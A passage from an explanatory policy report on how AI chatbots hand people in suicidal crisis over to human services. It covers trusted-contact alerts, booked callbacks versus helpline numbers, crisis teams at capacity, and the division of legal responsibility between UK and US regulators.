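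On Sunday, someone from the therapy service or its on-call partner checks that the crisis team reached him. Without this check, a missed call looks the same in the records as a successful handover.

#### Alerting a friend

ChatGPT now has a feature that resembles parts of this process. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), adults can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the conversation, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm came up, but none of the conversation is shared.

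The design gets consent in advance and shares very little information, which may make people more willing to use it. But a friend who accepted the role months earlier has not agreed to respond on any particular night, and may be asleep. The feature is also a poor fit for some people at risk. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden others, and someone who feels that way is unlikely to nominate a friend.

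Human review can also fail when there is too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that ChatGPT's alerts for parents of teenagers have also had problems.

Having a therapist doesn't guarantee that a human knows about the danger either. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend. People who want AI only alongside human care therefore need to specify what the human gets to see, because a therapist can't oversee a chatbot they don't know about.

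### A displayed number or a booked call

Most chatbots respond to a crisis with a helpline number. This is quick and works for anonymous users, but the person still has to make the call, often while exhausted or ashamed. Nepal and colleagues report that when people search online about suicide and see a crisis line, only a minority phone it. A participant in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI in a crisis, grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Others in the study later sought support from professionals or peers, so the advice has some use.

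With a booked call, the service phones the person. If they don't answer, the service knows and can try again, whereas nobody notices when someone decides not to phone a helpline. More people should therefore reach a human, but a booking doesn't guarantee it. Nepal and colleagues also note that many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis don't attend the follow-up they were referred to. The most encouraging figure on offers of further care comes from families for whom online CBT for OCD had not worked. Of these, 85% accepted in-person sessions, but they already knew the service and were not in a suicidal crisis.

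A chatbot can offer both a helpline number and a call. Someone in immediate danger needs a person now, so the chatbot should start the call instead of only displaying the number. Someone who has suicidal thoughts but no intention of acting on them could choose a time for a clinician to phone the next day, and keep the helpline number in case they feel worse overnight. To find out how much the booked call adds, researchers could give everyone in the second group the number, offer half of them a call as well, and compare how many in each half speak to a human within 48 hours.

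### When the receiving service is full

A crisis team that has no one free has not accepted the handover, even if its system automatically confirms that the alert arrived. The person who sent the alert must then try the next service on a list agreed in advance. Meanwhile, the chatbot should tell the user that nobody has taken the case yet. If the danger is immediate and no team can respond, the emergency services are the last resort.

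This will happen regularly where services are already under strain. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of more than 14,000 people about NHS community mental health services, in which 42% said their mental health had got worse while they waited for care. They also cite interviews in which staff in three NHS teams described their services as in chronic crisis.

A chatbot makes the shortage worse if it finds more people than the team can see. In the example of 10,000 users, the detector raised about 113 alarms a week. At half an hour each, staff would need 57 hours to follow them all up, or about 11 hours if the chatbot asked a question first and passed on only 22. If the team has five hours a week to spare, the service can safely offer the chatbot to fewer than half of those users, even with that question. The service could also make the detector stricter to stay within the team's hours, but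 it would then miss more people in danger.

If someone has suicidal thoughts but is not in immediate danger, a service at capacity can still offer an appointment date, a short check-in call before then and a safety plan for the meantime. It should not close the case just because the person can still use the chatbot.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

When a health service offers a chatbot, responsibility can be divided according to the stages of the handover. The developer is responsible for how well the software detects danger, and the health service for choosing that software and having somewhere to refer people. The crisis team becomes responsible when it accepts the case. A contract needs to set out this division, or each organisation can later argue that another should have acted.

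Responsibility depends partly on whether the chatbot is legally a medical device, because makers of medical devices have to show that their products are safe and report serious incidents. In the UK, the device rules cover some digital mental health products, such as those intended to diagnose or treat a condition. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would normally be covered, but a general assistant that gives the same person the same reply might not be. The MHRA says only that some of the chatbots people use for mental health may be regulated as devices and others may not.

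In November 2026, the MHRA and NICE launched a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work on such questions together. It was still inviting applications at launch, so it has not yet produced any rules on crisis response or handover. NICE's part takes place in a lab separate from its live evaluations, so taking part doesn't amount to NICE's approval.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also decides what counts as a medical device largely by its intended use. Its advisory committee on digital health met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the FDA had authorised at that time. The committee can recommend safeguards, but its advice doesn't bind the agency or any developer. A chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose can remain outside the device rules.

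Other laws only partly fill this gap. Britain's Online Safety Act covers some generative AI services, but general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions, according to Peart and colleagues. California and New York require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, all 17 chatbots already did so when a user first disclosed such thoughts. Neither state's law addresses distress that emerges gradually through an ordinary conversation. State bans on AI therapy also mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots.

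That leaves the courts, which act only after someone has been harmed. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. In February, OpenAI reported that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. As of October 2025, no court had decided whether the US law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts also covers AI-generated text.

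For now, much of the responsibility falls on users. The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed set their own limits on what they discussed with AI, but someone in a crisis may not be able to keep to them. Regulators could start by requiring companies with widely used chatbots to publish how many crisis alarms the chatbots raise, how quickly staff review them and how many of the users who trigger them reach a human. Companies that cannot determine the last figure would have to say so.
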